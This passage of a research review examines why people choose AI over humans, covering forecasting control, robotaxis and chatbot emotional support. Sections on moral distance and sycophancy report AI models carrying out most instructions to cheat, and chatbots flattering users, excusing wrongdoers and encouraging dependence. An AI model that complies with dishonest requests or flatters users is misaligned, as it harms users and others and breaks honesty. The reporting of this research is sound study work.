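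This finding seems to conflict with the pooled evidence that people are less accepting of AI when a task involves sensitive personal data. In a third result, from Brookings, Bambauer and Risch found that access to private information made no difference to people's choices. All three results can be true if people care separately about who can see their information and what the listener will think of them. A loan applicant may worry about a data leak without being ashamed of anything. A client in debt may not mind the company storing the conversation as long as no employee reads it. Chatbots may also attract people by agreeing with them or flattering them, which is different from not judging them.

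### Control

In a follow-up to those experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some people adjust a model's forecasts instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Participants predicted how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They were offered a bonus for accuracy and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% used the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

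The size of the allowance hardly affected how many people used the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% used the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. With allowances of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, the figures were 71%, 71% and 68%. Even if every 2-percentile adjustment were in the right direction, it would reduce the average error of 17.5 percentiles by no more than about 11%. People with this allowance used only 1.33 percentiles of it on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the forecast more than the power to correct it.

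Control also affected what people thought of the model. In a third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people either to use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten students or to adjust them. Everyone then chose a method for ten more students. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts also thought the same model was more accurate relative to themselves. The experiment's design may explain part of these differences, because people who couldn't adjust the forecasts made none of their own and so never saw how badly they would have done.

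Letting people adjust the model's estimates improved their results, because many would otherwise have ignored the model. In the second round of that experiment, people who relied on their own judgment were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who could adjust the estimates freely were off by 20.3, and those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). People had chosen their own methods by then, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

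Being able to adjust forecasts makes people more willing to use them, whether they come from a human or an algorithm. When Dietvorst and colleagues let people slightly adjust another participant's forecasts, the share who used them rose from 21% to 41%. For an algorithm's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%.

In newer work, too, people were more likely to use a model they could adjust. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The share who used the model was 51.1% when they couldn't adjust it and 73.9% when they could. The share was 63.9% with charts showing how the model worked and 60.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But not every kind of control helps. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025) studied different ways of selecting the information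 a model uses, and found that letting users choose the method had no effect. People may care more about being able to change an answer than about how the model arrives at it.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, which means that a random person who received such an intervention has about a 56% chance of responding more favourably than a random person who did not. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55, or about a 65% chance. The researchers consider it promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful and to describe the task as more objective. Neither approach makes the algorithm more accurate, so although both can help when people are ignoring a good algorithm, they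 could presumably also increase reliance on a bad one.

### Moral distance

People may feel less responsible for a dishonest act when something else carries it out, an effect often called moral distance. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned from one cent for each reported one to six cents for each reported six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

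| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to tell the program to report, for example, a six whenever the die showed a one. With the dial, they could ask for profit without telling the program how to misreport. The 15% is a strict measure, because any setting below maximum accuracy counted as cheating, but the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead. The researchers assigned the methods at random, so the difference can't be due to dishonest people choosing the vaguer ones.

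In a second group of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, about half did so, whichever method they were offered. Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. In later experiments, 74% of people who had tried both delegating and doing the task themselves said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. So moral distance seems to affect how people behave once they delegate more than whether they delegate.

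There is some evidence that distance from an act also affects whether people choose a machine or a human. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites experiments by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person, and dishonest people preferred to deal with the machine. But the paper's own finding was that people who delegated to artificial agents behaved more cooperatively in a game about avoiding a shared loss, so distance evidently doesn't always make people behave worse.

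Someone who wants to cheat may also prefer a machine for the practical reason that it is more likely to obey. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked AI models to cheat about as much as they asked human agents to in the die game, and slightly more in a game about tax. But the models carried out about 60–95% of the instructions to cheat fully, while human agents carried out only about 25–40%, even though refusing cost them money. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so current models may refuse more or less often. The results in the table don't depend on these models.

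### Price, speed and effort

Price mattered more than accuracy or speed in Bambauer and Risch's survey. When the algorithm cost less or offered a larger benefit, 61% of people chose it, compared with 43% when it had no such advantage. Speed had a smaller effect, with 57% choosing the algorithm when it was faster than the human and 48% when it was no faster.

Some people took the cheaper option even when they had reason to think it was worse. When an algorithm with a high error rate and a human of unknown accuracy cost the same, 26% chose the algorithm. When the algorithm was cheaper, 42% did. Choosing the cheaper option can be sensible when little is at stake, and people became more cautious as the stakes rose. For a gift card, 56% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% for a traffic fine.

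Being assigned an algorithm at the start influenced people's choices about as much as price did. Of the people who started with an algorithm, 62% kept it, while 42% of those who started with a human switched to the algorithm. The starting option made a 20-percentage-point difference, even though it was assigned at random and gave no information about which option was better.

These choices were hypothetical, so nobody waited for a loan or paid a fine. "Speed" in the survey also meant how soon the decision would arrive, not how much work the person would avoid. There is less direct evidence that people choose AI to save themselves effort. Reporting die rolls was dull and paid very little, yet only about half of Köbis and colleagues' participants delegated it when they had the choice. But reporting ten die rolls takes much less effort than an afternoon of paperwork, which many more people might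 be glad to delegate.

### What each reason predicts for checking

These experiments were about why people choose or use AI, and they did not follow people afterwards to see how carefully they checked its work. Still, each reason suggests a prediction. Checking is worth someone's while when:

chance that the AI is wrong × catch rate × cost of the error to that person > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, an uncaught error costs the person $200, and checking catches 60% of errors, then checking an answer saves them 0.05 × 0.60 × $200 = $6 on average. Checking is worthwhile if it takes less than $6 worth of their time.

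Someone who chose the AI for its competence expects few errors and will probably check its work less than a sceptic would. But they still have a reason to check when an error would be serious, and evidence of mistakes should worry them because it undermines their reason for choosing the AI. The danger is that they may have overestimated its accuracy, perhaps after reading an impressive description of its data.

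People who choose AI to save time have less reason to check its work, because checking uses up the time saved. If AI cuts a 30-minute job to 10 minutes and a proper check takes 15, they save only 5 minutes. People who choose AI for its price have a similar problem if they would have to pay someone else to check. Those who use AI because it was the default may never have considered how reliable it is.

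People who prefer AI because they want to avoid responsibility have less reason to check its work. If an employee can blame the system for a mistake, the mistake does them little harm, even if it does a customer a lot. People who have used a vague instruction to get something dishonest done have a reason not to check at all, because they would then know what the AI did for them.

Embarrassed clients can compare the AI's advice with a website or ask another AI, but getting a second opinion from a human would mean telling a person what they wanted to hide. People who want impartiality may also object to a human reviewer who could bring back the bias they were trying to escape. They would still have reason to examine the outcome, because Chugunova and Luhan's participants reacted strongly to inconsistent decisions.

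People who want control are the most likely to look at the AI's output, because they intend to change it, but they can change an answer without checking it. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were content with a limit on adjustments that was too tight to let them correct a serious error, and being able to adjust the model raised their opinion of it. Someone who has moved a forecast by one percentile may believe they have supervised the model, and trust it more as a result.

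## Do people choose robotaxis over human drivers?

Some people choose robotaxis, and many of them pay more for it. In San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, people can order a car with a human driver from Uber or Lyft, or a driverless car from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Passengers who choose Waymo spend their own money and trust a machine with their physical safety, which none of the experiments described so far required. But most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and even people who have started using Waymo seem to take most of their rides with human drivers.

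### What a ride costs

Obi, a company whose app compares ride-hailing prices, studied nearly 90,000 rides in San Francisco in spring 2025. The average fare was $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, and Waymo's cars took the longest to arrive. The price gap has since shrunk and then grown again.

| Period | Waymo's premium over Uber | Waymo's premium over Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 31% | 41% |
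| Late November 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 12.7% | 27.3% |
| March to mid-April 2026 | about 27% | about 34% |

The last row is an estimate. In April, Obi (2026) reported that average fares had risen since December by 18% at Waymo, 5% at Uber and 12% at Lyft. Waymo's average fare was therefore about 1.27 times Uber's (1.127 × 1.18 / 1.05), a premium of about 27%.

Those April figures come from searches in Obi's app, so they show what people could have paid, not which car they took. The quoted fares also leave out tips, which Waymo riders don't pay because there is no driver. At the late-2025 premium, someone who would have tipped an Uber driver 15% paid slightly less in a Waymo.

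Obi also surveyed over 500 riders in the three cities. Of those who had used Waymo, 70% preferred it to Uber or Lyft. According to Obi's press release, 42.7% of all respondents, including people who had never taken a Waymo, would pay extra for one. CleanTechnica (2025) reports figures that add up to the same total, with 16.3% willing to pay up to $10 more, 10.1% up to $5 more, and 16.3% less than $5 more, but it attributes them to Waymo users only. Obi's description is more likely to be right because Obi ran the survey. Almost 40% would pay only the same or less.

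Sources also differ on the size of the premium. According to heise online's *Waymo robotaxis are more expensive and arrive later than the competition*, customers were willing to pay an average of $11 more for Waymo than for Lyft and $9.50 more than for Uber. In Obi's data, Waymo's average fare was only $5.99 higher than Lyft's and $4.85 higher than Uber's, so the larger amounts are probably for busy hours.

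### How often people choose a robotaxi

Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It was Waymo's busiest month in the state, with 50% more rides than in September 2025, but rides for the quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter because July and August were weak. By then Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

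Robotaxis still have a minority of the market where they are best established. The research firm YipitData estimates that they took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Their share of rides is probably smaller, because each ride costs more. If robotaxi fares are 30% higher than other fares, 15% of spending is about 12% of rides.

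Robotaxis can gain a larger share of rides without drawing riders away from human drivers. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 268 established Uber customers who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025, comparing their rides in the first half of 2025 with those in the first half of 2026. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8%, close to the 13.2% fall among 9,493 Uber customers in the same cities who never rode a Waymo. Total rides per person rose from 22.8 to 25.3 among the Waymo adopters and fell from 12.9 to 11.4 among the others.

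The adopters averaged 18.6 Uber trips in the first period, so a 13.8% fall leaves about 16 in the second. The other 9.3 rides were with Waymo or Lyft. If they used Lyft no more than before, between five and nine of those rides were in a Waymo. So even these unusually keen customers took nearly two-thirds of their rides with Uber. They may have preferred Waymo each time but found it was too far away or didn't serve their destination. Receipts also can't rule out that they would have taken more Uber trips if Waymo hadn't existed.

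Human drivers seem to be losing work. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise. But customers who never tried Waymo also cut back on Uber, so Waymo may not be the only cause.

### Why riders and the public disagree

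Most Americans do not share the enthusiasm of Waymo's customers. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026 and published in July. In the survey, 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, while 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

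Riders may be more comfortable because the ride won them over, but the gap could also arise because people who already liked the idea were the first to try it, as with past experience of algorithms. Of every 100 adults, about two have ridden and are very comfortable, and nearly five are very comfortable without having ridden. Even if no ride changed anyone's mind, we would see these figures if about 30% of the very comfortable people had tried a driverless car, compared with about 3% of everyone else, which is quite plausible.

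Riders also differ from the general public in education and age. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car* and found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. The share was 12.8% among people aged 25–44 and 1.1% among those over 64. Some of these differences reflect where the cars operate and what they cost. In this survey, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders said they would be comfortable riding alone. Both figures are higher than Pew's because they include people who were only "somewhat comfortable".

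Some people who avoid Waymo may also avoid Uber, so discomfort with robotaxis doesn't necessarily mean they would rather be driven by a stranger. In a survey of Los Angeles County residents reported by LAist, 9% felt safe in a robotaxi, 12% felt safe using a ride-hailing app, and 27% felt safe driving themselves.

People may be growing more comfortable with autonomous vehicles. Obi (2026) reported in January that 63% of respondents to its second survey were comfortable with them, up from 35% in its first survey in spring 2025. However, the first survey covered riders in three cities, and the second covered 2,002 consumers in states with autonomous ride services, so the change may partly reflect who answered.

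Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, surveyed 30 people before and after their first ride in an autonomous vehicle. In late 2023, each took a 40-minute trip through Guangzhou, China, in a commercial robotaxi with no driver. Trust rose by 0.74 points on average on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to pay rose by 0.69 points among the men, with no clear change among the women. The willingness-to-pay scale included willingness to use a robotaxi if it were cheaper, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean someone would pay extra.

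The ride probably raised trust, though the study had no comparison group and two experimenters sat in the car. Every trip went smoothly, so these passengers, unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, saw no mistakes. A frightening swerve on the first ride might have lowered their trust.

### What riders are buying

Novelty explains some of the demand, and *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (Axios, 2026) mentions it as a reason people pay more. But customers in YipitData's study took five to nine Waymo rides in the six months after the period in which they first tried one, which is a lot to attribute to novelty alone.

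Many riders seem to value the absence of a driver as much as the quality of the driving. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 29, who had recently taken robotaxis. These riders treated the car as a semi-private space where they could do personal things without feeling they were intruding on anyone. They knew they were on camera and adjusted their behaviour, but mostly didn't mind the data collection. They were much like the embarrassed clients who preferred to confide in an AI.

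An older survey, J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* (2024), had similar results. It found that at the same price, 77% of robotaxi riders would choose a robotaxi when they needed a private conversation, but that riders preferred a human driver in an area they didn't know well.

Deng and He's interviewees also liked that the cars drove the same way on every trip and that the route and price were clear. They disliked the fixed pick-up points and the cars' excessive caution, and some didn't know what to do in an emergency. Low fares had first attracted many of them, but people in San Francisco pay a premium, so the same service may appeal to bargain hunters in one country and to people who want a small luxury in another.

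Tesla's robotaxis in San Francisco drive themselves but carry a human safety driver. The median fare there in Obi's data for late 2025 was $7.39 for Tesla and $17.25 for Waymo. People who only wanted software to drive them could have chosen Tesla for less than half the price, but they wouldn't have had the car to themselves. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla had only about 156 vehicles to Waymo's 1,000 or so, and its customers waited longer.

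### From the driver's seat to a remote centre

People who like robotaxis still want humans to supervise the cars. Nearly 70% of Obi's respondents wanted remote human monitoring. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four people wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and the same share thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable, but they were no less likely to want manual control or community oversight.

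Companies remove the human driver in stages. At Waymo, a specialist first sits behind the wheel while the software drives. Then the specialist leaves and only employees ride, and finally the public can ride. In early July 2026, Waymo was still preparing to remove the specialists from its cars in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and by early September it was opening its service to the public in all three cities.

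Waymo's remote staff assist the cars without steering them. When a car encounters something its software can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a query to a person, who answers it or suggests a way round while the software keeps control. Other staff talk to passengers who need support.

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 161,824 stops in California in which remote staff helped a car. Hubbard puts this at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about 4 for every 100 rides. But the cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles. If the stops were spread evenly over all miles, an average ride of 4.25 miles had about a 2% chance of including one.

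The car gets human help only on request, which may not be what people mean when they ask for monitoring. For most of a trip, no human is in the loop. The system also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and a car that mistakes a flooded road for a passable one will not request it. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that in 2026 a Waymo drove onto a flooded lane in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, and that the company then recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. The recall was that large because the cars share the same software.

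The main argument for requiring a human operator on board is that the operator could brake without a prompt from the car and could help passengers in an emergency. California allows companies to operate without one if they get permission. Waymo has permission. Tesla did not as of January 2026, and a Barclays analyst cited by Axios thought the process could take until 2027. Tesla's cars in San Francisco still carried safety drivers in April.

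However, keeping the operator means paying their wages and taking away the privacy that many passengers chose the robotaxi for. The operator may also be less useful than they look, because people who only watch can lose the skill they need to take over.

### What a passenger can and cannot judge

Passengers use the comfort of a ride to judge whether it is safe. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, asked 30 first-time riders to think aloud and rate their trust every two minutes. Trust rose over the ride for 11 people, fell for one, stayed constant for two and fluctuated for the other 16. Trust rose most often because the car drove smoothly and cautiously, such as by keeping a safe distance and giving way to pedestrians. It fell when the car did something unexpected, such as a puzzling lane change.

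These are reasonable things to notice, and some are relevant to safety, but passengers can read too much into them. One concluded that the car "must have gone through a lot of calculations" before choosing a lane, which a passenger couldn't know. Another pointed out that driving conservatively isn't necessarily driving safely.

Serious crashes are too rare for anyone to learn about them from their own rides. Waymo reports that over 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,026 crashes for humans and 185 for Waymo:

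- human drivers: 270 million / 1,026 ≈ one injury crash per 263,000 miles
- Waymo: 270 million / 185 ≈ one injury crash per 1.46 million miles

Someone who takes ten 4.25-mile rides a week covers about 2,200 miles a year. At that rate, they could expect an injury crash roughly once every 120 years with human drivers and once every 660 years with Waymo. The difference matters a great deal across a city, but a single passenger would almost certainly notice no difference in safety.

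The reduction was larger for crashes that caused serious injury or death (95%) and for injury crashes involving pedestrians (93%). These are Waymo's own comparisons and depend on how it estimates what human drivers would have done on the same roads, though it publishes its data and methods. The California regulator's data show improvement over time but don't compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although it drove 18% more miles. These counts include even minor contact, and the third-quarter rate was 6.0 per million miles.

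Critics object that a rate per mile makes robotaxis look safer than they are, because the cars spend so much time empty. Tumlin, one of the critics Mass Transit cites, argues that robotaxis add traffic, which makes crashes more likely, including ones they don't cause. With 47.9% of miles empty, Waymo drives 1.92 miles for every mile it carries someone. An injury-crash rate of 18% of the human rate then becomes 0.18 × 1.92 ≈ 35% per passenger mile, still a reduction of about 65%. This adjustment is too harsh for a comparison with Uber and Lyft, whose drivers also travel empty between customers. However, the calculation doesn't account for crashes between other vehicles in the extra traffic, which would not appear in Waymo's record.

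Waymo's safety record also isn't evidence that its competitors' cars are safe. A passenger who trusts robotaxis after a few good trips with Waymo may find another company's car just as smooth but be unable to tell from the ride whether it is as safe.

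## When do people turn to chatbots instead of people?

When people can get emotional support from either a human or a chatbot, they choose the human somewhat more often. Those who choose the chatbot mostly want a quick answer or are curious, and in everyday life some probably have nobody else to ask. Readers who don't know who wrote a comforting message usually prefer the AI's, and many still prefer it when they do know, so poor writing doesn't explain why people choose humans. People can like a chatbot's replies without going to it for help, and neither liking the replies nor seeking them out shows that they are good for people.

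### Whose replies people rate higher

For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts, five happy and five sad, and collected replies from people and from GPT-4. In two experiments, the human writers were online workers the researchers had selected for their compassionate replies. In the other two, they were volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Across the four experiments, 556 people read the replies in pairs, rated how compassionate each was, and said which was better.

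In the third experiment, 126 people rated replies without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI's replies 0.83 points higher than the crisis volunteers' on a five-point scale, and preferred them 74% of the time. Another 121 people, who saw accurate labels, rated the AI's replies only 0.38 points higher but still preferred them 62% of the time.

The result is limited evidence against the volunteers' skill. They train for telephone calls, but here they wrote short messages to fictional people. Their replies scored no higher than those of the selected online workers, so the task may have made little use of their training. The judges were also onlookers, who may not want the same things as someone in distress.

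Blind comparisons in medicine mostly favour AI as well. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* covers eight studies that measured empathy, which generally found AI's answers at least as empathetic as doctors'. In one, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to questions from an online forum as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of doctors' answers. In another, 64 patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy on average, and doctors' answers 2.70. These studies date from 2023 and 2024 and compare written answers, not consultations.

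People seem to value empathy more when they believe it comes from a human. In the nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people received AI-written replies about emotional situations of their own. Participants who were told that a human had written their reply found it more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. Those who suspected that an AI had helped the "human" valued the reply less.

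In one of these studies, 725 participants described a recent experience and then waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote to them. The effect was *d* = −0.34, which means a reply labelled as an AI's had about a 40% chance of being rated higher than one labelled as a person's. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect was −0.47, or about a 37% chance, so people still rated replies lower when they were labelled as an AI's.

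Both sets of results can hold because they measure different things. When readers know the source, the AI's lead depends on how good its text is and on how much the label costs it. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' third experiment, the text was worth 0.83 points and the labels cost 0.45:

0.83 − 0.45 = 0.38

Rubin and colleagues gave everyone AI-written text, so their study could measure only the negative effect of the AI label, not any advantage from AI writing better than a human.

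| Experiment | What differed between the replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, no labels | The text | AI ahead by 0.83 points out of 5 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, true labels | The text and the label | AI ahead by 0.38 points out of 5 |
| Rubin and colleagues | The label | Human ahead (*d* = −0.34 in the study above) |

The AI's lead also depends on who the human writers are. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) always truthfully told participants who wrote each reply. On a seven-point empathy scale, AI replies scored 0.83 points higher than replies by undergraduate research assistants, but only 0.18 points higher than a set by crisis volunteers and other selected writers. A very good human writer might therefore outscore the AI even when readers know who wrote each reply.

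Labeling a reply as human or AI matters most when the reply expresses care. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that showed understanding almost the same whether they thought a human or an AI had written them. They rated replies that shared their feelings or expressed concern higher when they thought a human had written them. This distinction is reasonable, because readers can tell from the text whether it describes their situation correctly but not whether anyone is concerned about them.

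### Whom people choose

Wenger and colleagues let people choose who would reply to them, whereas in the experiments so far the researchers decided. In the most realistic of their four studies, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and said whether they wanted a human or ChatGPT to reply to each. They knew that they would later receive replies to two of the six from the sources they had chosen.

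People chose the human 58.4% of the time in one study and between 57% and 62% of the time in the other three. This preference was fairly weak, and not everyone shared it. About 48% of people chose the human for most of their situations, 26% chose the AI for most, and 26% split their choices evenly. After reading the replies, people rated the AI's as more empathetic than the humans' by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and said the AI's replies made them feel more heard.

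People may choose humans partly because they underestimate how good the AI's replies will be, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the other three studies, participants chose 16 or 20 times and read a reply after each choice. They had many chances to learn that they liked the AI's replies more, yet on average they still leaned towards the human.

A better explanation may be that people want something from a human besides the text. When Rubin and colleagues offered a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one, many people chose to wait for the human. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some waited just to have a human read what they had written, without getting a reply. They evidently wanted another person's attention, which a chatbot can't provide by writing better.

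People also put less effort into a conversation when they think their partner is a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner of their own gender. The partner's answers had been written beforehand, some by real students and some by an older Google model playing fictional ones. In conversations about personal subjects, students who thought their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to the real students, apparently because the AI revealed more about the fictional students it played. Students who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it, though they still felt some closeness.

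The choices in Wenger and colleagues' studies leave out much of what matters in everyday life. The human was a stranger and cost the participant no more than the AI did. In everyday life, a friend may know the whole history but be asleep, a therapist may be expensive, and someone ashamed of a problem may not want to tell any person about it.

### Replacing a person or filling a gap

Many people, especially young ones, take personal matters to chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys. In one, by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, 30% of teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of real people for "serious conversations". In the other, *Singles in America*, nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. Judging by its name, the second survey probably provides little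 evidence about married people.

Neither figure shows how often a chatbot replaced a conversation with a person. "Instead of real people" could describe a teenager who had a sympathetic parent to talk to, or one who had nobody. Suppose 100 teenagers take a serious problem to a chatbot, and 70 of them would otherwise have told no one. The chatbot has then replaced 30 conversations with people. A survey that only counts users would give the same result if it had replaced 70.

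If a company makes customer service callers go through a chatbot before they can reach an employee, nearly all of them will use the chatbot, including those who repeatedly ask for a person. High usage then reflects the company's choice. To learn what customers prefer, the company would have to offer both from the start, with similar waiting times, and count how many choose each.

A chatbot used when no one else is available only has to be better than nothing, but one used instead of a friend has to be compared with what the friend would have said, which may have been less welcome. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average. These models were from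 2025 or earlier, and the forum isn't infallible, but someone who asked a chatbot instead of the forum would often have avoided criticism.

People who first turn to a chatbot because no one else is available could later use it even when friends are available, if they get out of the habit of asking them. One-off experiments can't detect this change. Researchers would have to follow the same people over months and record who else they talked to.

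### Why liking a chatbot is a poor test of its quality

People tend to think better of an assistant that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes talking with GPT-5 about a subject such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against. Participants who shared the assistant's opinion found it more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it.

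The same model seemed more competent to people whose side it took. The researchers assigned the assistant's opinions at random, so the people who agreed with it can't simply have got a better assistant. The effect was modest. A participant's opinion correlated at 0.24 to 0.29 with their trust in an assistant that argued for that side, so opinions accounted for about 6–8% of the variation in trust.

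Participants also misjudged which assistant influenced them. They found the one that agreed with them more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of that change may be a statistical artefact, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and here a milder answer would count as movement towards the assistant that disagreed.

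Flattery has a similar advantage over criticism, and it can change what people intend to do. In a live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat each person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who got the flattering version felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got the critical one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

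The experiment did not test a neutral version of the model. A model that treats every user as morally in the wrong will sometimes be unfair, and people may have disliked the unfairness more than they enjoyed the flattery. The newer *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a neutral baseline assistant with mildly flattering, strongly flattering and objective assistants. On five-point scales, the objective assistant scored 0.64 points lower than the baseline for satisfaction and 0.78 points lower for respect.

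The objective assistant also scored 0.47 points lower for satisfaction than the mildly flattering assistant and 0.52 lower than the strongly flattering one. Both gaps are smaller than the 0.64-point gap between it and the baseline assistant, so the flattering assistants did no better than the baseline. People seem to have penalised objectivity without rewarding extra flattery, perhaps because the baseline assistant was already agreeable enough for them.

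Knowing that flattery comes from a machine doesn't seem to protect people from it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the flattery research, adds an experiment in which 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply supposedly from a human or an AI. As in Rubin and colleagues' studies, people thought less of the reply when they believed an AI had written it. But flattery made them feel more in the right by about the same amount either way.

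Real conversations provide similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them, then appeared to send the messages with few or no changes.

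Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some people who sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

This finding shows that a high approval rate doesn't reliably rule out such problems, but it doesn't show that users liked the conversations because they were harmful. Conversations about relationships may get more approval than conversations about spreadsheets, whatever the chatbot says. Perhaps few users rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. The researchers also mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what people did afterwards.

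### Approval as a form of oversight

A thumbs-up can affect other conversations, because companies use human preferences to train their models. In a common method that Sharma and colleagues describe, a company collects people's judgments of replies and trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict them. It then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Companies can also use ratings and return visits to decide which version of a chatbot to release.

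A small preference for flattery can have a large effect in this process. Suppose 100 people compare an honest reply with a flattering one, and 55 prefer the flattering one. In a standard preference model, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

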